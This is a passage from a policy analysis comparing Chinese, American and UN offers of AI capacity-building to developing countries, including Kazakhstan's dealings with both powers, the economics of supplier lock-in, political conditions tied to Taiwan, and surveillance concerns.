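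The clearest sum on offer is $50 million in American aid to Panama for an AI system that checks and tracks cargo, which makes sense in a country with one of the world's busiest canals. All of Xi's training places might cost China about the same amount. But Panama is one of the richer countries in Latin America, and the system will benefit American importers as well as Panamanians.

Other projects include an economic security zone in the Philippines and the Foundry School, for which Stanford University will help develop courses in advanced manufacturing. In August the State Department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

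In early December the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco and proposed a $250 million fund. It was not yet clear who would pay into the fund or who would check its spending, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026). Even so, the sum is larger and more definite than any China has attached to Xi's promises.

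### How the two offers compare

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Free downloads and cheap online models; charges for other help mostly unpublished | Commercial prices, with help in finding loans |
| Conditions | Few published; political filtering in many models | No Chinese companies in the package; security checks for many chip buyers |
| Control | A country can keep and change a downloaded model | Mostly services that the supplier runs |
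| Public money announced | No budget | $50 million for Panama; $250 million fund proposed |

Ng and Chan noted that people across the developing world often find Chinese models more affordable than American ones, most of which are closed. But a model is only one part of a working system. Suppose Ghana's health ministry wants software to help nurses read chest X-rays. An American consortium could supply the servers, the model, the security and perhaps the training under one contract, which would suit a ministry with few engineers. A Chinese model would save money only if the ministry could find people to adapt and maintain it.

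The American conditions are stricter but easier to find, because the Commerce Department published them. They also apply to the sellers. The ministry could probably buy an American package for its hospitals and let its schools use Qwen, and neither government would have much power to stop it. A country that wants many advanced chips has less freedom, because American officials can attach conditions to a licence, as they did with Qatar.

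A ministry's control over a model depends less on whether the supplier is American or Chinese than on whether the ministry has downloaded the model or only rents it. American consortia may include American open-weight models in their packages. These lag further behind the leading closed models than the best Chinese open-weight models do, but they are probably good enough to read X-rays.

### A seat at the UN

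The UN has no chips or models of its own to promote, so its help would arouse less suspicion, but it also has far less money. Its work on AI follows the Global Digital Compact, a nonbinding agreement that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. The Compact led to a regular meeting of governments and a panel of scientists, and it called for ways to fund AI capacity in developing countries.

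The first meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than two weeks before Xi's speech. Governments, companies and researchers discussed the AI divide, human oversight and other subjects, and Guterres listed capacity among his four priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Every country could take part, which matters to the 118 countries missing from other discussions. But the Dialogue makes no binding rules and provides no money or computing power.

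*UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that the 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI began a three-year term in February. The panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva and warned that safeguards were not keeping up with what AI can do. Its reports could be useful to a ministry with two people working on AI, because they are free and come from neither a company selling AI nor a rival government.

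The United States has become less supportive of the UN's work on AI. In March 2024 it led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which more than 120 countries sponsored. Two years later, the Assembly appointed the panel over American objections. China, by contrast, has supported the UN in almost all its documents on AI, while building its own organisation in Shanghai.

### A network and a fund

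The UN's practical help is supposed to come through a fund and a network of training and research centres that would assist developing countries. Guterres said in July that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres (*Remarks by UN Secretary-General António Guterres on Artificial Intelligence*). This is a cheap way to begin, since many of the centres probably exist already. The network will help Malawi only if a centre offers places to Malawians and someone pays for their flights.

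The Global Fund for AI is meant to help with the costs. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February, Guterres set a target of $3 billion, sixty times the American aid for Panama, to fund skills, data and affordable computing power. In Shanghai, he said he would "soon" put forward recommendations for the fund, but gave no sum.

Four months later, on 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The participants proposed that governments, companies and charities give every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also asked governments and investors to put more money into AI capacity in the Global South. The pool proposal is more specific than anything in the Compact, but Xinhua mentioned no pledges. Guterres leaves office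 at the end of December, as allAfrica (2026) noted, so most of the fundraising will fall to his successor. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, call the choice of successor critical.

A pool could be fairly cheap. A thousand chips at $30,000 each would cost $30 million, 1% of the fund's target, before paying for servers, electricity and staff. If the eight members of the East African Community shared them equally, each would have 125, enough to run a few copies of a model as large as Kimi K3 or to adapt many smaller ones to local languages. The pool could be housed in Kenya, which needs no American licence for the chips. But three of the eight members, Somalia, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, are under American arms embargoes, so under the November rule the pool would need permission from Washington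 to supply their companies with much computing power.

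## What do developing countries and analysts make of the offer?

The foreign leaders who spoke after Xi in Shanghai were friendly about China's offer, but none promised to give up American technology. Kazakhstan, whose president called Xi a great leader "of historic scale", had joined the American-led Pax Silica three weeks earlier. Analysts disagree about whether the offer frees poorer countries from dependence on American companies or only makes them dependent on Chinese ones.

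### Compliments and requests in Shanghai

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, who sat beside Xi and spoke directly after him, came closer to Xi's warning than any other visiting national leader. He said that no country should remain only a consumer of AI and that this was "about justice and fairness", according to his office's account of the speech, *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Akorda, 2026).

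Tokayev's requests are a better guide to his aims than his compliments. He offered to host the first meeting of China's new organisation, WAICO, in Astana and asked for its Central Asian office. He also proposed common standards for testing AI systems, a permanent group of experts on regulation, and an international network of AI schools. The Times of Central Asia's *Tokayev Offers Astana to Host New Global AI Body's First Meeting* (2026) concluded that he wanted Kazakhstan to help write the rules as well as build the technology at home.

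Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, was more guarded. He called for an "open, multi-aligned architecture", China Daily reported, which means working with several powers without choosing between them. Cambodia is one of China's closest partners. The former American official Henrietta Levin notes in *China Will Always Be a Developing Country* that it hosts the only naval station China has managed to set up abroad since its base in Djibouti. If even Cambodia wants to avoid choosing, other governments probably do too.

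Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, praised Xi's foresight and welcomed WAICO. Thailand's experience with Chinese technology and trade has been mixed. Levin reports that 2,000 Thai factories closed in 2024, mostly because of competition from Chinese imports.

The two prime ministers also had a reason to come unrelated to AI. Their armies had clashed on the border in late 2025, and Chinese state media presented their visit as part of Beijing's efforts to settle the dispute, according to KrASIA. Their kind words are therefore weak evidence of how much either country wants Chinese AI.

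### Africa, Latin America and India

Much of the African and Latin American praise reported in Chinese media came from individual experts. Yang quoted Alex Gakuru, who runs a technology law centre in Kenya, as saying that China offers partnership where Western countries offer aid. In Argentina, the academic Hernan Borisonik called China's initiatives a crucial contribution because they treat AI governance as a shared challenge. He also thought it naive to dismiss the strategic reasons behind other countries' technology controls, a more balanced view than most in the article. As head of the South Centre, a Geneva-based organisation of developing countries, Carlos Correa came closest to speaking for governments. He called the founding of WAICO "very encouraging".

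African and Latin American governments have responded mostly by signing agreements, usually the WAICO agreement or, in Argentina's case, Pax Silica. Signing shows more interest than praise does, but it doesn't commit a government to buying Chinese products or letting Chinese engineers run a data centre.

In 2024 South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, told Xi in front of reporters that South Africa wanted to narrow its trade deficit with China and attract "job-creating investments". He was talking about trade in general, but by the same standard a Chinese company that trained South African engineers to build AI products would be more welcome than one that sold finished products.

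Public opinion may make the offer easier to accept. Levin cites polls in Argentina, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa in which people preferred China to the United States as a regulator of AI. But those polls came before Xi's speech, and other surveys suggest that views of China have become less favourable across the Global South. The ratio of positive to negative views was 2.3 to 1 before 2020 and has been 1.7 to 1 since.

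India's government has shown its view mainly by staying out of WAICO and joining Pax Silica. India wants to lead the Global South itself, and in January 2023 it held a "Voice of Global South" summit without inviting China, whose foreign minister did not use the term "Global South" until that July. Joining an organisation in Shanghai that presents itself as the answer to the Global South's call would mean accepting China in that role.

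### How help can turn into dependence

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China wrote for DigiChina that the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries dependent on its AI stack. At least one Chinese scholar, Di, seems to regard this as a strength. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di compares the spread of open models among foreign developers and the Global South with Mao Zedong's strategy of taking the countryside first and surrounding the cities.

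A series of sensible decisions can make it expensive for a customer to leave its Chinese suppliers, even if nobody forces it to stay. Suppose the tax office of a small African country accepts cheap Chinese servers to help it detect fraud. Its programmers write software for Huawei's Ascend chips, which use different tools from Nvidia's, so they would have to adapt and retest much of it before it ran well on American chips. The office stores its records with a Chinese cloud company and connects its payment system to that company's services. It then adopts a technical standard that suits these products and sends twenty employees to China to learn to use them.

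The cost of switching suppliers limits how far a customer can bargain. If a rival would charge $1 million a year and moving would cost $1.5 million, switching would cost $6.5 million over five years. The current supplier can therefore charge up to $1.3 million a year, 30% more than the rival, before the customer would save money by leaving. A supplier's government could use the same margin to ask for political favours instead of money.

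American companies can trap customers in the same way. Lawrence Loh of the National University of Singapore told Yang that "AI lock-ins" could leave poorer countries permanently dependent on the Global North and lead to a new AI colonialism. His argument applies just as well to Chinese suppliers. Correa warned more neutrally of dependence on "external actors".

### Why several suppliers may help

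The usual reply is that a country with two possible suppliers is better off than a country with one. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, strengthen this reply. If the tax office kept its records in common formats and used an open-weight model that ran on both kinds of chip, switching suppliers might cost $250,000 instead of $1.5 million. The office would then have a reason to switch once its supplier charged over 5% more than the rival.

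Gakuru's example of a better partnership is a language model for Lao, which Chinese technology companies helped Laos develop in 2025. He admires the Lao government's part in it and thinks other countries could preserve their languages in the same way. The model would make Laos more independent if people there hold the weights and the data and know how to retrain it. If they need a Chinese company for every update, the model would still be useful, but Laos would depend on that company for the long term.

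The most ambitious defence of China's offer comes from Warwick Powell, an adjunct professor at Queensland University of Technology and a columnist for the Chinese news site Guancha. Powell (2026) argues in *What Does Xi Jinping's Landmark AI Speech Mean for the Global South?* that American AI amounts to "techno-colonialism", because a few companies own the models, chips and data centres and collect payments from everyone else, much as colonial powers drew wealth from their colonies. He adds that customers risk losing the service whenever Washington changes its policy. The American order that cut foreigners off from Claude in June supports this last point well.

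Powell calls the alternative "Digital Westphalia", after the 1648 peace treaties often credited with establishing the principle that states should not interfere in one another's affairs. Each country would control its own data and adapt open models to its own needs, and common standards would let its systems work with those of other countries. He thinks China can make this affordable because it produces everything from chips to applications and because industrial electricity in some of its regions costs about $0.04 per kilowatt-hour, a third of the American price. He adds that cheap Chinese models are already gaining users in India, so a government's coolness towards Beijing doesn't stop its companies from using them.

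His case is stronger for models that a country downloads and modifies than for the rest of the Chinese stack. Cheap electricity lowers the price of computing in China, but foreign customers benefit only if they rent from a Chinese data centre, which is the kind of dependence he wants countries to escape. He criticises Nvidia for tying customers to its software but treats Huawei's combination of chips and software as an advantage. Huawei has made some of its software open source, which should make switching away easier, though engineers would still have to move the programs.

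### Kazakhstan's two suppliers

Kazakhstan is a good test of both arguments because it deals with both the United States and China. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June, according to its government's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026), and WAICO on 16 July. In October it was still the only country in both, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

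| | From the United States | From China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and equipment | Nvidia H200 chips in both national supercomputers; 100,000 newer chips planned | Agreement by the sovereign wealth fund to buy Huawei equipment |
| Data centres | Firebird's project in the coal town of Ekibastuz | Hengtong's agreement on basic principles for the same site; a separate 100-megawatt centre with China Energy |
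| Cloud and models | Google cloud node agreed for Astana; Meta's weights behind two Kazakh-language models | Extent unclear |
| Partnerships and research | A Firebird laboratory | Huawei's partnership with the AI ministry; a university memorandum with a Shanghai institute |

Much of this is still only planned. Officials value the agreements with Firebird and Nvidia at $10 billion and expect at least $3 billion a year in export revenue, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Secures $10 Billion AI Investment With NVIDIA, Firebird*. But The Next Web's *Kazakhstan signs a $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird* reports that most of the money is only in a memorandum. The Chinese package is no firmer. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan and China Sign Deals Worth Over $15 Billion* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan signed more than 70 documents worth over $15 billion in Shanghai, but these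 also covered cars, ports and farming, and most have no public financing schedule. The plan for the China Energy centre dates from an earlier visit to Beijing, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan, China to Build Advanced Green Data Center*.

So far Kazakhstan depends most on the United States. Its first supercomputer was late because it had to wait for an American export licence. The Ekibastuz project also needed a licence and has now received it, according to DKNews' *NVIDIA Founder Says Kazakhstan Is Emerging as Part of Global AI Infrastructure*. Chinese equipment therefore gives Kazakhstan an alternative to American technology, although China is itself short of advanced chips and probably could not replace 100,000 Nvidia chips.

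The two Kazakh-language models support the argument for adaptable technology. Their developers built them from weights Meta published, and can keep using and changing the models without asking Meta or Washington for each new version. With some work, they could also move the models to Chinese chips.

There is less evidence that having two suppliers has brought better terms. Tokayev told Chinese executives that he wanted research centres and joint development, "not simply to attract capital", according to Fergana's *Kazakhstan, China Sign $15B in Deals During Tokayev's Shanghai Visit*. It is unclear whether any Chinese company accepted this as a binding condition, or whether Huawei lowered a price because of competition from Nvidia.

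Washington may also stop Kazakhstan from keeping both. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reported that American officials began signalling in September that it might have to choose. In Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.' As the U.S. and China divide the world* (2026), the State Department said more bluntly that countries could not be trusted members of Pax Silica while taking a substantial part in initiatives with a competing vision. China's embassy replied that the two powers should use their strengths together and that major countries should not own AI. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, said Kazakhstan did not want "this binary choice" but was in a "very precarious spot".

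Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, sees more opportunity in this rivalry. He told the Associated Press, in a report that Fortune published, that Beijing has to court other countries to build a coalition, while Washington already has many allies. He said this gives power to the "swing countries" in between. Washington's threat is still serious for a country that gets its best chips from American companies, but it would be harder to enforce for software. Geo News' *Choosing sides in the AI race* (2026), a commentary by Mustafa Bilal, argues that AI models are much harder than chips to control across a whole country. American officials can hold up a shipment of chips, but they can hardly check which models Kazakh offices have downloaded.

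Most poor countries also have less to bargain with than Kazakhstan, which has critical minerals, coal, and a railway route that carries most of the rail freight between China and Europe. But Kazakhstan imported nearly 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity from Russia in 2025 to cover a shortage, and the first two units at Ekibastuz would use about 2.19 billion a year at full load. Unless Kazakhstan builds more power stations, escaping dependence on two countries could make it more dependent on Russia.

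### Is China still a developing country?

Critics such as Johanna Costigan find China's claim to be a developing country hard to believe, given its economic power. Chinese officials answer that membership of the Global South does not depend on wealth. In March 2025 foreign minister Wang Yi said China belongs because it fought colonialism alongside other members and shares their goal of development. When China gave up the benefits of developing-country status in World Trade Organization talks later that year, its representative said it would "always be a developing country".

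This answer has some merit because the Global South has no income limit and includes the wealthy United Arab Emirates. By giving up special treatment in trade talks, China also weakened the suspicion that it claims developing-country status only for the benefits.

More seriously, Levin fears that trade with China keeps countries at their present stage of development. In 2025 China exported $1.6 trillion of goods to the Global South, compared with $1 trillion to the United States and Western Europe combined. Many of the countries that buy these goods sell China raw materials, which Chinese companies process at home for a larger profit. Chile's largest steelmaker suspended work at its main plant because Chinese steel was selling for 40% less than steel cost to produce locally.

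Indonesia made Chinese companies invest in processing nickel there instead of shipping out the raw ore. That is some of the best evidence for the bargaining argument, but it worked because the companies badly needed Indonesia's nickel.

Cheap imports also do the most harm where they displace local producers. Levin acknowledges that Chinese electric cars make life better in a country without a car industry. Malawi has almost no local AI companies that cheap Chinese services could put out of business, so it has more to gain and less to lose than India, where firms such as Sarvam AI are trying to sell their own models.

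### Taiwan and political conditions

Beijing would be unlikely to support a language model of Taiwan's own, the example Costigan gives, and it may also want countries that accept its offer to back its position on Taiwan. Levin reports that China used to ask only that developing countries accept that Taiwan is part of China, but now also presses them to endorse "reunification" without conditions. Eleven countries in the Global South still have diplomatic relations with Taiwan. China has blocked imports of coffee and macadamia nuts from Guatemala, one of the eleven, and has pressed the neighbours of Eswatini, another, to keep the Taiwanese president's plane out of their airspace.

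China already ties trade benefits to diplomatic recognition. In May 2026 it removed tariffs on goods from the 53 African countries that recognise Beijing, leaving out only Eswatini, which does not. Eswatini belongs to the African Union, for which Xi promised an AI centre. Guatemala, which also does not recognise Beijing, belongs to the Latin American grouping that he also named. Xi did not say whether citizens of either country could use the centres.

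Most governments would give up little by taking the offer, since they already accept Beijing's position on Taiwan and have little reason to dispute it. China also seldom objects to how its partners govern themselves. Viet Nam's experience suggests that China tolerates some disagreement. In September 2025 Viet Nam's president apparently declined to endorse Xi's plan for reforming global governance, but the country still joined WAICO as a founding member in July 2026.

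### Surveillance

People who worry about surveillance may fear that a Chinese supplier could pass data to Beijing, or that a government could use Chinese technology to watch its own citizens. Levin, who discusses surveillance only briefly, writes that Chinese hardware and software bring surveillance capabilities to the countries that adopt them, and that China has expanded its partnerships with foreign police and security services. She gives no example from the AI programmes Xi announced.

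The risk varies considerably by product. A system that combines cameras, identity records and police files could reveal people's daily movements, while a flood warning reveals almost nothing about those who receive it. Two projects in Kazakhstan therefore deserve closer checks than a weather service does. The country has agreed to work with the Chinese company Nuctech on inspection systems for border checkpoints, and Tokayev expects the "smart city" technology in Astana to spread to all the big cities.

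Powell replies that American technology has similar dangers, including hidden weaknesses and US legal claims to data held by American companies. Avoiding Chinese technology would therefore not prevent foreign spying. A ministry gets better protection by running a downloaded model on its own secure server.

That does not protect citizens from the ministry. Kazakhstan's new constitution guarantees the protection of personal data, but people need independent courts to enforce that right against their own government. Powell's Digital Westphalia also gives states control over data while offering little protection to people whose own state is the danger.

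### Does it matter why China is offering?

The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), from an Australian security think tank, calls the offer largely self-serving. It argues that Beijing wants to catch up in AI and spread rules that ignore human and political rights, and that developing countries "should not be fooled". It also criticises Xi's complaint about national security because his own government has restricted exports of rare earths.

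The Strategist doubts that the effort will succeed, because China and Russia found few supporters for the treaty on weapons in space that they proposed in 2008. The comparison is rather weak, since the treaty asked governments to accept a restriction, whereas China is now offering them training, software and a seat in an organisation.

The offer can still be useful even if it is self-interested. Kenya can benefit from a cheap model even if the company that built it wants customers and Beijing wants votes. Masalimova's remarks suggest that at least some officials in the region understand this and want to take what is useful from both powers.

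China's motives matter more for how long the offer will last. The Strategist quotes Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, saying that China wants access to foreign chips, talent and open-source work "because that is what it needs at this stage". China may need them less later, and countries that only rent Chinese services would then have to accept whatever new terms they were offered.
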